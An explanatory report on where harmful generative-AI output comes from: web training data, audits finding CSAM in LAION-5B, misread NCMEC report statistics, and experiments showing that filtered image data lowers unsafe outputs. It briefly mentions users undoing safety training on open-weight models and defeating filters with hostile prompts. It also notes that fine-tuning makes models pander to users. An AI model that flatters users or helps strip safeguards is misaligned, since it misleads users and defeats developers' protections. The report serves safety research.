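# Harmful output from generative AI: the roles of unfiltered training data and malicious users, and the safeguards used against misinformation, deepfakes, violent and sexual imagery

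## How generative models learn from web data, and what counts as harmful output

Generative AI models learn patterns from very large collections of examples and use them to produce text, images, audio or video. Many of those examples come from the public web, where automated programs copy billions of pages and pictures with little human checking. This web-scale training data includes encyclopaedia articles and holiday photographs, but also pornography, gore, hoaxes and some material that is illegal to possess. People have used the trained models to invent news, depict real people in sexual scenes and commit fraud with cloned voices.

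Harmful output can come from what the model learned in training and from what its user wants from it. How much each contributes determines where safeguards are needed. A filter on users' requests cannot correct a false claim that the model learned in training, and someone can still upload a stranger's photograph to a model trained on clean data.

### From web page to released model

Building a text generator starts with a crawl of the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes free copies of the web, released an archive of 2.2 billion pages in November 2026. Developers usually combine many such archives. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an unusually full account of how the data is then filtered and sorted. The developers started with 104 archives containing 252.6 billion documents. They used a blocklist of web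 addresses to remove spam and adult sites, then simple rules to remove pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive, too full of symbols or not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing copies and near-copies reduced the total to 9.7 billion. One small classifier then sorted the pages into 24 topics, including "Adult Content", and another scored each page for quality, so that the developers could choose how much of each kind to use.

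The blocklist works by address, so it misses an explicit story on an unlisted site. False claims get through even more easily, since none of the steps in *Olmo 3* tests whether a page's claims are true. The quality classifier was trained with chat answers and plain-language explanations as its good examples, so a fluent page of medical nonsense could well outscore a clumsy but accurate one.

An image generator needs pictures paired with text that describes them. The easiest text to obtain is alt-text, the short description that a page's author attaches to a picture for readers who cannot see it. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) built an open training set from 2.9 billion raw pairs, most of which had alt-text captions and came from public collections such as LAION-5B. They first filtered out images below a minimum size or a minimum score for visual appeal. They then dropped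 1.29 million images that an earlier safety revision of LAION had flagged. Next, they ran three safety classifiers (models that label content as safe or unsafe under a written policy) and removed any image that at least one of them flagged, which eliminated another 1.19 million. After they also removed duplicates, stock photographs and watermarked pictures, 103.8 million pairs remained.

Other filters had already cut the pool by roughly 96 per cent before the safety step removed about 2 per cent of what remained, so most of the discarded images were rejected for being small, ugly or repeated. Aubin and colleagues accept that their classifiers miss some unsafe images, and they advise anyone who deploys a model trained on the set to run another classifier on its outputs.

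Wrong captions are a separate problem because they teach a model wrong links between words and pictures. Aubin and colleagues added image descriptions generated by four models. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) describes a similar approach for LAION pictures because alt-text is often noisy, though its developers kept some of the web captions that matched their pictures well. Machine-generated captions can also contain invented details.

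Commercial developers tend to publish less. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a paper on the safety of fast image generators, says that image-model makers usually do not disclose their training data in detail. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) does describe seven stages of filtering, including one filter for sexual, violent and otherwise offensive pictures and others for blur, rotation and garish colour. The web is also no longer the only source of training data. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure*, which the German maker of the FLUX image models last revised in June 2026, lists privately acquired data, work by paid contractors, synthetic data and usage data. Any of these can bring in harmful material that a web blocklist would not catch.

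A text generator learns from the collection by repeatedly predicting the next word of a passage, while an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. An image generator of the common "diffusion" type learns to recover a picture from visual noise. A text encoder turns the picture's caption into numbers that guide the recovery, and later does the same with a user's prompt. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, this first training stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Material has to be chosen before this stage, because any harmful page still in the collection helps to shape the weights and can't afterwards be deleted from them as a file could.

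Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. For text models, the main method rewards answers that human raters prefer, and raters can favour a refusal when a request is dangerous. But human approval is a flawed guide to good behaviour, so the method also reintroduces some harm. The *International AI Safety Report* describes models that pander to the user as a result. For image models, Black Forest Labs (2026) reports several rounds of targeted fine-tuning that suppress certain concepts to guard against misuse through written prompts and uploaded pictures.

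The last step is release. A closed model stays on its provider's servers, where the provider can screen prompts and generated pictures, keep records, block accounts, and fix a fault for every user at once. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives weight to the advantages: poorer research groups can adapt such a model to a minority language, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But users can also switch off the filters or undo the safety training, and nobody can recall the copies. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM: sexually explicit depictions of anyone under 18), write that most AI-made abuse material now comes from open models. Hosting sites can delist a harmful model, which hinders casual users more than determined ones.

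### Two routes to harmful output

One way a generative model produces harmful output is by reproducing what its training data contained. A text generator trained on thousands of pages that repeat a false health claim may repeat it to someone who asks an innocent question. An image generator trained partly on pornography can produce pornography when prompted to.

The second route requires no harmful examples. Kale and colleagues trained image models on photographs of blonde people and, separately, on photographs of people in glasses, with no picture that showed both. Given enough examples, the models could draw blonde people in glasses. The researchers used hair and glasses as stand-ins for the two concepts that worry them, ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography, because generating that combination is a crime in the United States, even for scientists. Combining things that a model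 saw only separately in training is called concept composition. Models also use this ability for harmless requests, such as drawing a lighthouse made of cheese, so developers could not remove it entirely and still have a usable product.

Users exploit a model's ordinary abilities in several ways. Some write a hostile prompt, a request worded to obtain harmful output. Others upload a photograph of a real person and ask for a sexual version of it, as many users of the chatbot Grok did around the turn of 2026. More skilled users fine-tune an open-weight model on pictures they choose. According to Kale and colleagues, offenders have done this with existing abuse images to imitate particular victims.

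In practice, the training data and the user often both contribute to harmful output. An intimate fake of a colleague takes her face from an uploaded photograph, but the model must also have learned to depict naked bodies, and the *International AI Safety Report* treats nudity in the training data as a contributor to such fakes. Black Forest Labs says it filters data, removing chosen material before training, because a user may elicit something harmful that was in the data or may succeed by "combining lawful features into an unlawful composite image". It is therefore hard to tell from a single harmful image what caused it. To separate the two causes, researchers have to change the data while holding the prompts fixed, or change the prompts while holding the data fixed, and compare the outputs.

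### Four categories that overlap

Misinformation is false or misleading content, and it is called disinformation when it is deliberate. A deepfake is a synthetic or altered image, video or audio recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Violent imagery shows injury, killing, cruelty or their aftermath. Sexual imagery shows nudity or sexual acts. It includes child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without their consent.

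Under these definitions, whether a picture is violent depends on what it depicts, whether it is a deepfake depends on what the person shown really did, and whether it is NCII depends on what that person agreed to.

Suppose that a week before an election, an anonymous account posts a synthetic video of a candidate having sex and captions it as a leak. The video is sexual imagery. It is also a deepfake because she did no such thing, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) because she never consented, and disinformation because of the caption. If the platform labels it "AI-generated", viewers are much less likely to be deceived, but the video still violates the candidate. If the platform deletes it as nudity, the rumour may still spread. The *International AI Safety Report* lists driving people out of politics as one purpose of defamatory fakes and extortion as another use of fake intimate images,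 so the video could do harm before anyone published it.

### "Unsafe" under a policy, "illegal" under a law

A safety classifier applies a policy that somebody wrote, and that policy may be very simple. *Haste Makes Waste?* counts an image as unsafe if a detector finds at least one exposed body part from a list of five. This rule could flag a photograph of breastfeeding and would miss a sexual scene between clothed people.

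In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) used a broader policy with nine categories, including sexual content, violence, drug use, animal cruelty and disasters. Many lawful images fall into these categories. When the team ran four classifiers on the same 10,000 images from one model, the share labelled unsafe ranged from 9.2 to 19.3 per cent. An "unsafe rate" depends on both the policy and the software that applies it, so it means little unless both are known.

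Friedrich and colleagues also warn against treating such figures as evidence that a model makes illegal content. CSAM and NCII are legal categories whose definitions vary between countries, and the researchers could not lawfully have trained or tested a model on such material. According to Kale and colleagues, who focus mainly on the United States, reporting hotlines and the police may hold CSAM, but only the police may generate it to test a model. Developers mostly work from hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known files. They test their models on harmless substitutes or skip the test. Outside researchers therefore have the least direct measurements of the category where the law is strictest.

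A classifier also cannot determine from a file alone whether the people shown consented or whether the content is true, and a better policy would not fix this. For example, a policy against violent imagery would probably flag a photograph of bodies in a bombed street, though newspapers in many countries may lawfully print it and readers may need to see it. The same photograph is honest reporting when its caption gives the right date and place, but misinformation when the caption names another war.

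A medical picture of a breast examination would fail the exposed-body-part rule, just as pornography would. Aubin and colleagues concede that their deliberately strict filters may remove harmless images from the training set. Crude text filters have the same problem, because an article on suicide prevention contains many of the words they flag.

A nudity classifier may label a picture correctly and still fail to distinguish private use from abuse. If two adults take a nude picture for themselves and one of them posts it after a break-up without the other's consent, the classifier flags it with the same score both times. Only the posting is abuse, but the score doesn't reflect what the two people agreed to.

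Many text classifiers misjudge news reports that quote a false claim. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tried to handle such reports by sorting web pages into safe, "topical" (pages that discuss a harm) and "toxic" (pages that promote it). Their classifier did well on sexual material, where 92 per cent of the pages it called toxic matched the reference labels. For ideological harm, which includes misinformation and conspiracy theories, the figure was 64 per cent, and the classifier missed over two-fifths of the toxic pages. Across all categories, most of its false alarms were pages that merely reported an incident. The reference labels came from a larger model that was also prone to mislabelling such pages, so these scores are approximate. A developer who deleted every page the classifier flagged would lose some that report on a hoax in order to refute it.

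### Where safeguards act

Unlearning means changing a trained model's weights so that it no longer produces a given concept. Kale and colleagues consider it too weak to rely on against CSAM because hostile prompts can defeat existing methods. Retraining the model without the material is the sure alternative, they say, but it can be prohibitively expensive.

The other safeguards act at different stages of a model's development and use. Those that run during use are effectively optional on an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model can remove them.

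| Stage | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Collecting data | Blocklists of websites; hash matching, which compares a file's fingerprint with those of known illegal files; data filtering with safety classifiers |
| First training | A text encoder that its makers have trained to weaken unsafe concepts |
| Fine-tuning and testing | Training the model to refuse harmful requests; suppressing chosen concepts; trying hostile prompts before release |
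| Use | Classifiers on prompts, uploads and outputs; grounding, which makes a model base its answer on documents that it retrieves at the time of the question |
| Circulation | Watermarks, signals hidden in generated content for software to recognise; provenance metadata, signed information about how a file came to be; user reports, takedown and legal penalties |

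## What audits have found in web-scale training datasets

An audit examines the training data instead of a model's output. Nobody can look through billions of pictures or pages, so auditors either check a random sample and extrapolate, or run software over the whole collection. Sampling works for common material. If 2 per cent of web pages are pornographic, a random sample of a million pages will include about 20,000. But a sample that size will probably miss anything as rare as one file in six million. Most researchers also cannot legally look at child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even if they find it.

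The search for CSAM therefore usually starts with hash matching. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, and software treats two files as a match if their hashes are close enough. Allowing a larger difference between hashes catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

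With either kind of hash, software can find a file only if someone has already found it, checked it and put it on a list, so it misses new photographs of abuse and newly generated synthetic images. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the national hotline, does most of this checking and listing. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review a picture or video at least three times before they add its hash to the list. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

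Auditors use classifiers and nearest-neighbour searches to look for unlisted files. A nearest-neighbour search converts each picture into a list of numbers and retrieves the pictures whose numbers are closest to those of a known example. Both methods produce only candidates, which someone with legal authority to view the pictures must confirm.

### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of 5.8 billion web links to pictures, with their captions. The non-profit LAION assembled it from Common Crawl's archives, and developers download the pictures themselves. Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image generator, was trained on parts of it.

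Early audits of LAION's collections looked for many kinds of harm at once. Friedrich and colleagues credit Abeba Birhane and her co-authors with showing that large image collections contain a good deal of hate speech, pornography and stereotyped pictures. Birhane's papers with co-authors include *Multimodal datasets* (2021) and *Into the LAION's Den* (2024). DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* quotes Birhane's team describing material that sexualises Black women and fetishises Asian women, as well as images of rape and explicit pictures published without consent.

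In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported a search of LAION-5B specifically for CSAM. David Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, combined perceptual and cryptographic hash matching with nearest-neighbour searches and classifiers. The researchers did not view any abuse images. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they sent their matches to NCMEC, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed those it could.

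404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the audit found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. The other 2,218 may also include abuse material, because confirmation was not possible in every case. The confirmed items are about one in every 5.8 million links. Thiel's count also left out intimate pictures of adults published without their consent, which no scan of the files alone could identify.

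LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, complaining that it had learned of the findings from the press a day earlier. But the problem can't have been a complete surprise. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* quotes a LAION engineer who had told a researcher that the team tried to remove illegal links but could give "no guarantee all of them are out".

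LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had obtained 14 million hashes from the Canadian centre, 2.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation (a British hotline) and 3,114 from Thiel (LAION, 2024). It had stored hashes of the dataset's images the year before, so it could compare the lists without opening any suspect links, and it removed 2,236 links.

Thiel's short list matched 1,714 links, compared with 1,129 for the Canadian list and 18 for the British one. At least 1,089 of the 2,236 links, about half, matched only Thiel's hashes, so an exact comparison with the hotlines' large lists alone would have left them in the dataset. The hotlines' lists probably missed these links because LAION compared cryptographic hashes, which miss a resized copy of a listed picture, while Thiel had also used perceptual matching and searched for unlisted files.

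LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then, and it cites the figure to rebut claims that the dataset held many thousands. The bound holds only for material that the hotlines and Thiel had identified by July 2024, and nobody knows how many unlisted files remain.

LAION also removed links to material other than suspected CSAM. The stricter of its two new versions omits about 176 million links, 3 per cent of the original, to remove most sexual and other explicit pictures. Both versions omit another 399 links because Human Rights Watch warned that the pictures might reveal private details about children, although LAION could confirm this for only some of them. These changes did not affect copies that people had already downloaded, and LAION could only urge their owners to delete or clean them.

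### One image collection, two contamination rates

For lawful material such as nudity or gore, auditors usually report a contamination rate, the share of training examples that a stated classifier labels unsafe. Like the unsafe rate of a model's outputs, it varies widely with the classifier. Friedrich and colleagues checked 7.94 million pictures, and their main classifier flagged 1.2 per cent. When they kept only pictures that three other classifiers also labelled safe, they discarded 14.7 per cent of the remainder. The contamination rate is therefore about 1 per cent by the first method and nearly 16 per cent by the second. Two or more of the other three classifiers flagged only 1 per cent of the pictures that the main one had passed, so most of the extra discards were flagged by just one classifier.

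Earlier image generators made all the pictures in this pool, so avoiding the open web does not guarantee a clean collection. Weapons made up the largest share of the flagged pictures (37.5 per cent), followed by nudity (27.9 per cent). Counting only the pictures flagged for pornography would give a much lower rate.

Aubin and colleagues, who built the 2026 image collection MONET, checked its filtering by hand. They took a small set of explicit pictures and inspected the 100 nearest neighbours in the filtered data, which then held 118.6 million images. They found nothing harmful. This is some evidence that the filters caught pictures resembling those examples, but the check could easily have missed harmful pictures that looked different. Unlike Thiel, they were also auditing their own dataset.

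### Amazon's million reports

The largest recent search for CSAM in training data became public through a misunderstanding. American technology companies must report suspected CSAM to NCMEC, and the reporting form has a checkbox marked "Generative AI". Companies ticked it when a model had produced an abuse image, when a user had tried to make one, or when the company had found an old abuse photograph in data it was collecting for training.

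NCMEC counted 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported the new total under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet". Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* reports that the newspaper ran a correction the next day, saying that the total also included attempts to create such material, but that this was still wrong about most of the reports. NCMEC wrote of an "alarming increase", and the press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim.

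About 380,000 of the 485,000 reports came from Amazon. According to a January 2026 Bloomberg story, reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, Amazon had checked data gathered for training, mostly from outside sources, against a list of known abuse images. It reported every match and removed it before training. None of the reports concerned AI-generated material.

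The day the story appeared, the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn published an open letter, *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. She calculated that at least 78 per cent of the "Generative AI" reports in that half-year involved no AI-generated abuse images. She blamed both the single checkbox and Amazon, whose reports had included neither the files nor their hashes. NCMEC replied that a better form would not help if companies chose to leave out the details.

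Most of the matches that Pfefferkorn's letter treated as real abuse images were false positives. Amazon had already told Bloomberg that it used a deliberately loose matching threshold. In a letter to the US Senate that April, Amazon (2026) said a human review had confirmed that 4,376 of the 1,098,047 items it had reported in 2025 were CSAM. Amazon withdrew the other 99.6 per cent of the reports as false positives.

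Even a scanner that is rarely wrong can produce such a high share of errors when the material it looks for is rare. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If that means at least two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand, but those errors still outnumbered real CSAM by about 250 to one. They hardly matter for filtering, because a developer with billions of pictures can discard a million harmless ones. The hotline, however, received a million reports it could not act on. Amazon has since given NCMEC the web addresses it had for the confirmed items and says it has tightened its detection.

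Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that scans of their training data had found possible child sexual abuse material, which they reported. Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training data, and Meta would not say whether it had found any.

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the total of 1.5 million AI-related reports for the whole of 2025:

| What the report concerned | Reports |
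|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies identified in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate it from an uploaded picture and a written prompt | over 30,000 |
| Users altering CSAM files with AI tools, without a written prompt | over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as abusive chats | 3,000 |
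| Some link to generative AI, but too little information to say what | over 133,000 |

These figures also weaken the more optimistic interpretation that spread after the correction. In January Pfefferkorn concluded that reports of AI-generated CSAM were very low in volume. That fits the 7,000 reports of people generating or possessing it, but another 175,000 describe users who tried to make it or who altered existing abuse files. Companies also under-label the AI-generated files they report. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* says that its staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated pictures and videos among the files reported from 2023 to 2025, while the companies had marked only about 11,000. The misuse is therefore substantial, but a fraction of what the headlines suggested.

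The mistaken version has entered the research literature. Kale and colleagues write in the introduction to their 2026 position paper that NCMEC received more than 440,000 reports of "AI-generated material" in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023 and 2024, which implies a rise of more than sixtyfold. Most of the reports in the first figure came from Amazon's scans of training data, so a reader who took it at face value would wrongly blame users for hundreds of thousands of reports. The second figure is about a tenth of NCMEC's total for those two years. Without Amazon's reports, NCMEC received about 105,000 in the first half of 2025, roughly three times the pace of 2024, or more if Amazon's reports also raised that year's total. The paper's case for new safety methods rests mainly on the legal limits on research and does not depend on the larger figure.

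### Toxic pages and pages about toxic things

Auditors of text can read the pages they sample, which makes the work easier, but they have to judge each page's purpose. Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft sampled one million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The last two are widely used text collections filtered from Common Crawl's archives. OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o followed written instructions to label each page as safe, topical (about a harm) or toxic (promoting it).

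| Share of pages, per cent | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, all categories | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| – sexual | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| – ideological, including misinformation | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| – hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| – illegal activities | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| – self-inflicted harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Topical, all categories | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

Sexual pages are much rarer in the two filtered collections, C4 and FineWeb, than in the raw crawl, as one would expect from filters that look for explicit words. But the share of ideologically harmful pages is more than twice as high, presumably because the filters removed pornography, spam and shopping pages and kept articles, so anything written like an article makes up more of what is left. The share of topical pages probably rose for the same reason, since news, health and legal pages are more common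 in C4 and FineWeb.

These shares are small, but they can represent many pages because the collections are so large. Misinformation and biased narratives make up 46 per cent of the toxic ideological pages, or less than 0.3 per cent of FineWeb. If 0.1 per cent of a crawl of 2.2 billion pages promoted falsehoods, that would be 2.2 million pages.

The misinformation estimates are also the least reliable in the table. Two human experts labelled 491 test pages, and GPT-4o's labels agreed fairly well with theirs on sexual content. On ideological harm, however, GPT-4o missed 43 per cent of the pages the experts called toxic, and a fifth of its own toxic labels were wrong. The team had also chosen test pages rich in harmful material. Such pages are rare in a random crawl, so harmless pages mislabelled as toxic could make up a larger share of the count there, much as they did in Amazon's scans.

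GPT-4o is too costly to run on every page of a web crawl, so the team used its labels to train a small filter. They scored the filter against GPT-4o's labels with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision (the share of flagged pages that were harmful) and recall (the share of harmful pages that were flagged) are high. The filter scored 0.91 for sexual content, 0.61 for ideological harm and 0.51 for hate and violence, where it caught only 44 per cent of the toxic pages.

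The filter's false alarms come mainly from pages that report a harm without promoting it, which helps to explain why sexual content scores so much higher. A pornographic site and an article about pornography's effect on relationships use mostly different language, but a newspaper's account of a racist speech can repeat whole paragraphs of it, adding only a few words of attribution. The study covered only English pages.

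Strict filtering for misinformation also removes some of the reporting that exposes it. Filtering for pornography has this problem much less, which is one reason to expect data filtering to work better against sexual output than against false claims.

### Which news sites keep AI crawlers out

A dataset's contents also depend on which sites allow crawlers. Most large sites publish a robots.txt file that lists the crawlers their owners want to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, but earlier research found that the main AI crawlers generally follow these requests.

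Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a working robots.txt file, 60.0 per cent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, against 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites with such a rule had risen from 23 per cent in September 2023 to half by January 2024.

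Common Crawl's own crawler is the most relevant one for web-scale training data. By May 2025, 48 per cent of reputable sites and 3 per cent of misinformation sites barred it. If the crawler obeys these restrictions, a new archive will cover about half of the reputable sites and nearly all of the misinformation sites, which will almost double the ratio of misinformation sites to reputable ones. This ratio is based on the number of sites, though, and reputable outlets may publish many more pages.

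Popularity does not seem to explain the difference. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found a clear gap among less visited sites, and 10 of the 14 most popular misinformation sites they could check placed no limits on AI crawlers.

Some sites go further and refuse to send pages to visitors that identify themselves as AI crawlers. Reputable and misinformation sites differ less in this respect than in their robots.txt rules. Anthropic's ClaudeBot was turned away by 24.8 per cent of reputable sites and 25.6 per cent of misinformation sites, and both Anthropic crawlers in the test were turned away by 16.9 per cent and 9.8 per cent respectively. Misinformation sites are therefore less open in practice than their robots.txt files suggest.

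Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training set, so the effect on models is an inference. Older archives still contain news pages from before the restrictions, and developers combine many archives and can also pay publishers for access. The effect is most likely for recent events, which the older archives don't cover. A developer without licences would have fewer reliable accounts of those events to offset false ones.

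### Why a finding in the data does not explain the output

A link in LAION-5B does not establish that a particular model was trained on the image it points to. Developers used parts of the dataset, often after filtering them, and links stop working over time. For most models, outsiders cannot check whether a given image was in the final training data.

Even if a model did train on the file, the effect on its output remains unknown. According to Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, the CSAM in the dataset probably has some influence, but its presence does not prove a drastic effect beyond what the model could do by combining sexual content with ordinary pictures of children. The report's greater concern was repeated copies of the same image, which could strengthen a model's ability to reproduce a specific victim. Amazon removed the material and knows of no instance in which its models generated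 CSAM, but this does not show that the removal made a difference, because nobody trained a second model on the unfiltered data for comparison.

Text audits have the same gap. Mendu and colleagues tested how existing models continue harmful passages, but left training a model on their filtered pages for later work. Kale and colleagues list as an open question whether removing, say, 99.9 per cent of the harmful examples is enough to stop a model from learning a concept. Only controlled training experiments, such as those Friedrich and colleagues ran with lawful images, can answer this.

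## Training experiments: does removing harmful images make image models safer?

Training an image generator from scratch is expensive, so few researchers have trained one with harmful images and another without them to compare their outputs. The earliest evidence comes from companies that filtered their training data before releasing a model and described what changed.

### Early filtering: GLIDE, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2

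OpenAI's image generator GLIDE is the most drastic case of filtering. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, feared that their strongest model would make convincing deepfakes and disinformation much easier to produce, so they released only a smaller one. To train it, they collected several hundred million web images and used classifiers to remove pictures of people, violent pictures and hate symbols. They checked a sample by eye and found no people that the filter had missed. They could not get the finished model to produce a recognisable human, even with hostile prompts.

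The filter also stopped users with harmless requests from getting pictures of people. The released model drew an orange triangle and a recycling symbol less accurately than a model of the same size trained on OpenAI's full dataset, probably because it had less data to learn from. It also reproduced some stereotypes, producing more pink toys and stuffed animals for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys".

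Nichol and colleagues also connected the filtered model to CLIP, a separate model trained on unfiltered data that scores how well a picture matches a text. Together, the two models could produce some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery. CLIP did about as well with another freely available generator, so releasing the filtered model added little to what people could already do. Still, the filtering limited only that model, and anyone could combine it with others.

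OpenAI wanted DALL-E 2 to be able to draw people, so it removed only graphic violence and sexual content from the training data. OpenAI says it set its classifiers to discard doubtful images too, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. To test the filters, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model "generally produced less explicit or graphic content" when asked for it. OpenAI gave no figures for the size of the improvement.

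OpenAI's filters discarded about 5 per cent of the dataset, most of it harmless. As a side effect, they reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14 per cent, but of "man" by only 6 per cent. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model had drawn mostly men, and the filtered one drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected that this happened because web images show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that its classifiers might also be biased.

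OpenAI corrected the imbalance caused by filtering by giving some images more weight in training. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50 per cent of the cats and 75 per cent of the dogs. Two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats, but counting every dog picture twice restores the balance. After OpenAI applied this method to its own data, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1 per cent of their original values. OpenAI later loosened the sexual-content filters for DALL-E 3. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists a larger training set and less bias against generating women among the benefits, and describes refusals by ChatGPT as an additional safeguard.

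Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 as an open-weight model in November 2022, so it couldn't rely on refusals. According to the model card on Hugging Face, the developers filtered their LAION images with LAION's own detector for sexual content. Fortune (2022) reported that Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users the company had to prevent either pictures of children or pornographic pictures. Some users protested, including a moderator of one online community, quoted by The Decoder, who objected that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing anything. Mostaque replied that users could fine-tune the model on sexual content. He meant to reassure them, but his reply also shows how easily they could undo the filter. The filter was incomplete even without fine-tuning. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues,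 2025) notes that other researchers later obtained explicit pictures from the Stable Diffusion 2 models.

### One model, seven datasets

In May 2026 Friedrich and colleagues published a controlled comparison, which these early accounts lack. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter image generator from scratch on each of seven datasets and kept all other settings fixed. They then generated 10,000 pictures with each model, using 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 hostile ones, 1,000 for each of the nine categories in their safety policy. Four safety classifiers judged the pictures, and the figures below come from the main one.

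Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which supplied some of the computing power. Most of the training images came from datasets built with the company's FLUX models. The company filters its own training data, so it has a stake in the findings, but the team has made its models, images and labels available to other researchers, who can check the results.

Friedrich and colleagues started with their pool of 7.94 million AI-generated images (the original dataset). They made a clean dataset by removing the 96,000 images that the main classifier had flagged. They also made two dirtier datasets by adding duplicates of the flagged images until these made up 5 per cent of one and 9.6 per cent of the other. The remaining three datasets are smaller.

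| Training set | Unsafe share, per cent | Unsafe images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts, per cent | Harmless prompts | Hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million, clean | 0 | 0 | 16.6 | 1.2 | 18.3 |
| 7.9 million, original | 1.2 | 96,000 | 20.6 | 0.9 | 22.8 |
| 8.2 million, enriched | 5.0 | 412,000 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 28.2 |
| 8.6 million, enriched | 9.6 | 829,000 | 26.4 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| 1 million | 1.2 | 12,100 | 21.5 | 0.6 | 23.8 |
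| 100,000 | 1.2 | 1,200 | 23.5 | 1.4 | 26.0 |
| 1 million, enriched | 9.6 | 96,000 | 26.2 | 1.5 | 29.0 |

Among the four large datasets, more unsafe training images led to more unsafe outputs, but the effect levelled off. The first 1.2 per cent of unsafe images raised the rate of unsafe outputs by 4 percentage points, while going from 5 to 9.6 per cent raised it by less than one. The clean model also had the lowest rate under the other three classifiers, and the 5 per cent model again had a higher rate than the original.

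The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Friedrich and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run), models trained on the clean dataset averaged between 14.5 and 19.3 per cent unsafe outputs, while those trained on the original dataset averaged between 21.6 and 22.0 per cent. Every clean model had a lower average than every original one, by about 2 to 7 points. In the published grid of these results, the first row repeats the first column for both datasets, which looks like a copying error, but the ranges are the same without that row.

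### Proportion or number?

The large datasets cannot show whether the share or the number of unsafe images matters, because the two usually rise together, but the smaller datasets can. At 1.2 per cent contamination, the model trained on 1 million images did about as badly as the one trained on 8 million, though its dataset contained an eighth as many unsafe images. Putting all 96,000 unsafe images into a set of 1 million raised unsafe outputs from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent. The share therefore seems to matter, but not the number by itself. The rate of unsafe outputs also rose when the dataset had only 100,000 images, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to the small set's lack of variety.

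Repetition is another possible explanation. Every training run processed 25.6 million images, counting repeats, so each picture came up about three times in the large datasets and about 26 times in the sets of 1 million. Unsafe pictures in the enriched small set were therefore repeated far more often. To test whether this mattered, Friedrich and colleagues doubled the training time for a model whose dataset had 0.6 per cent contamination. Its unsafe rate rose only from 18.4 to 18.8 per cent, whereas doubling the contamination to 1.2 per cent without the extra training added 1.6 percentage points. This supports their interpretation, although they ran the longer training only once.

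Removing a given share of unsafe pictures helped as much with 8 million training images as with 1 million. Nobody has tested whether this holds for billions of images. If it does, removing very rare material will barely change what a model can draw in general. Confirmed CSAM made up about one in 5.8 million links in LAION-5B, far below the lowest contamination level that Friedrich and colleagues tested. Developers still have to remove such files, whatever the effect on a model's general abilities.

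### How much filtering helped

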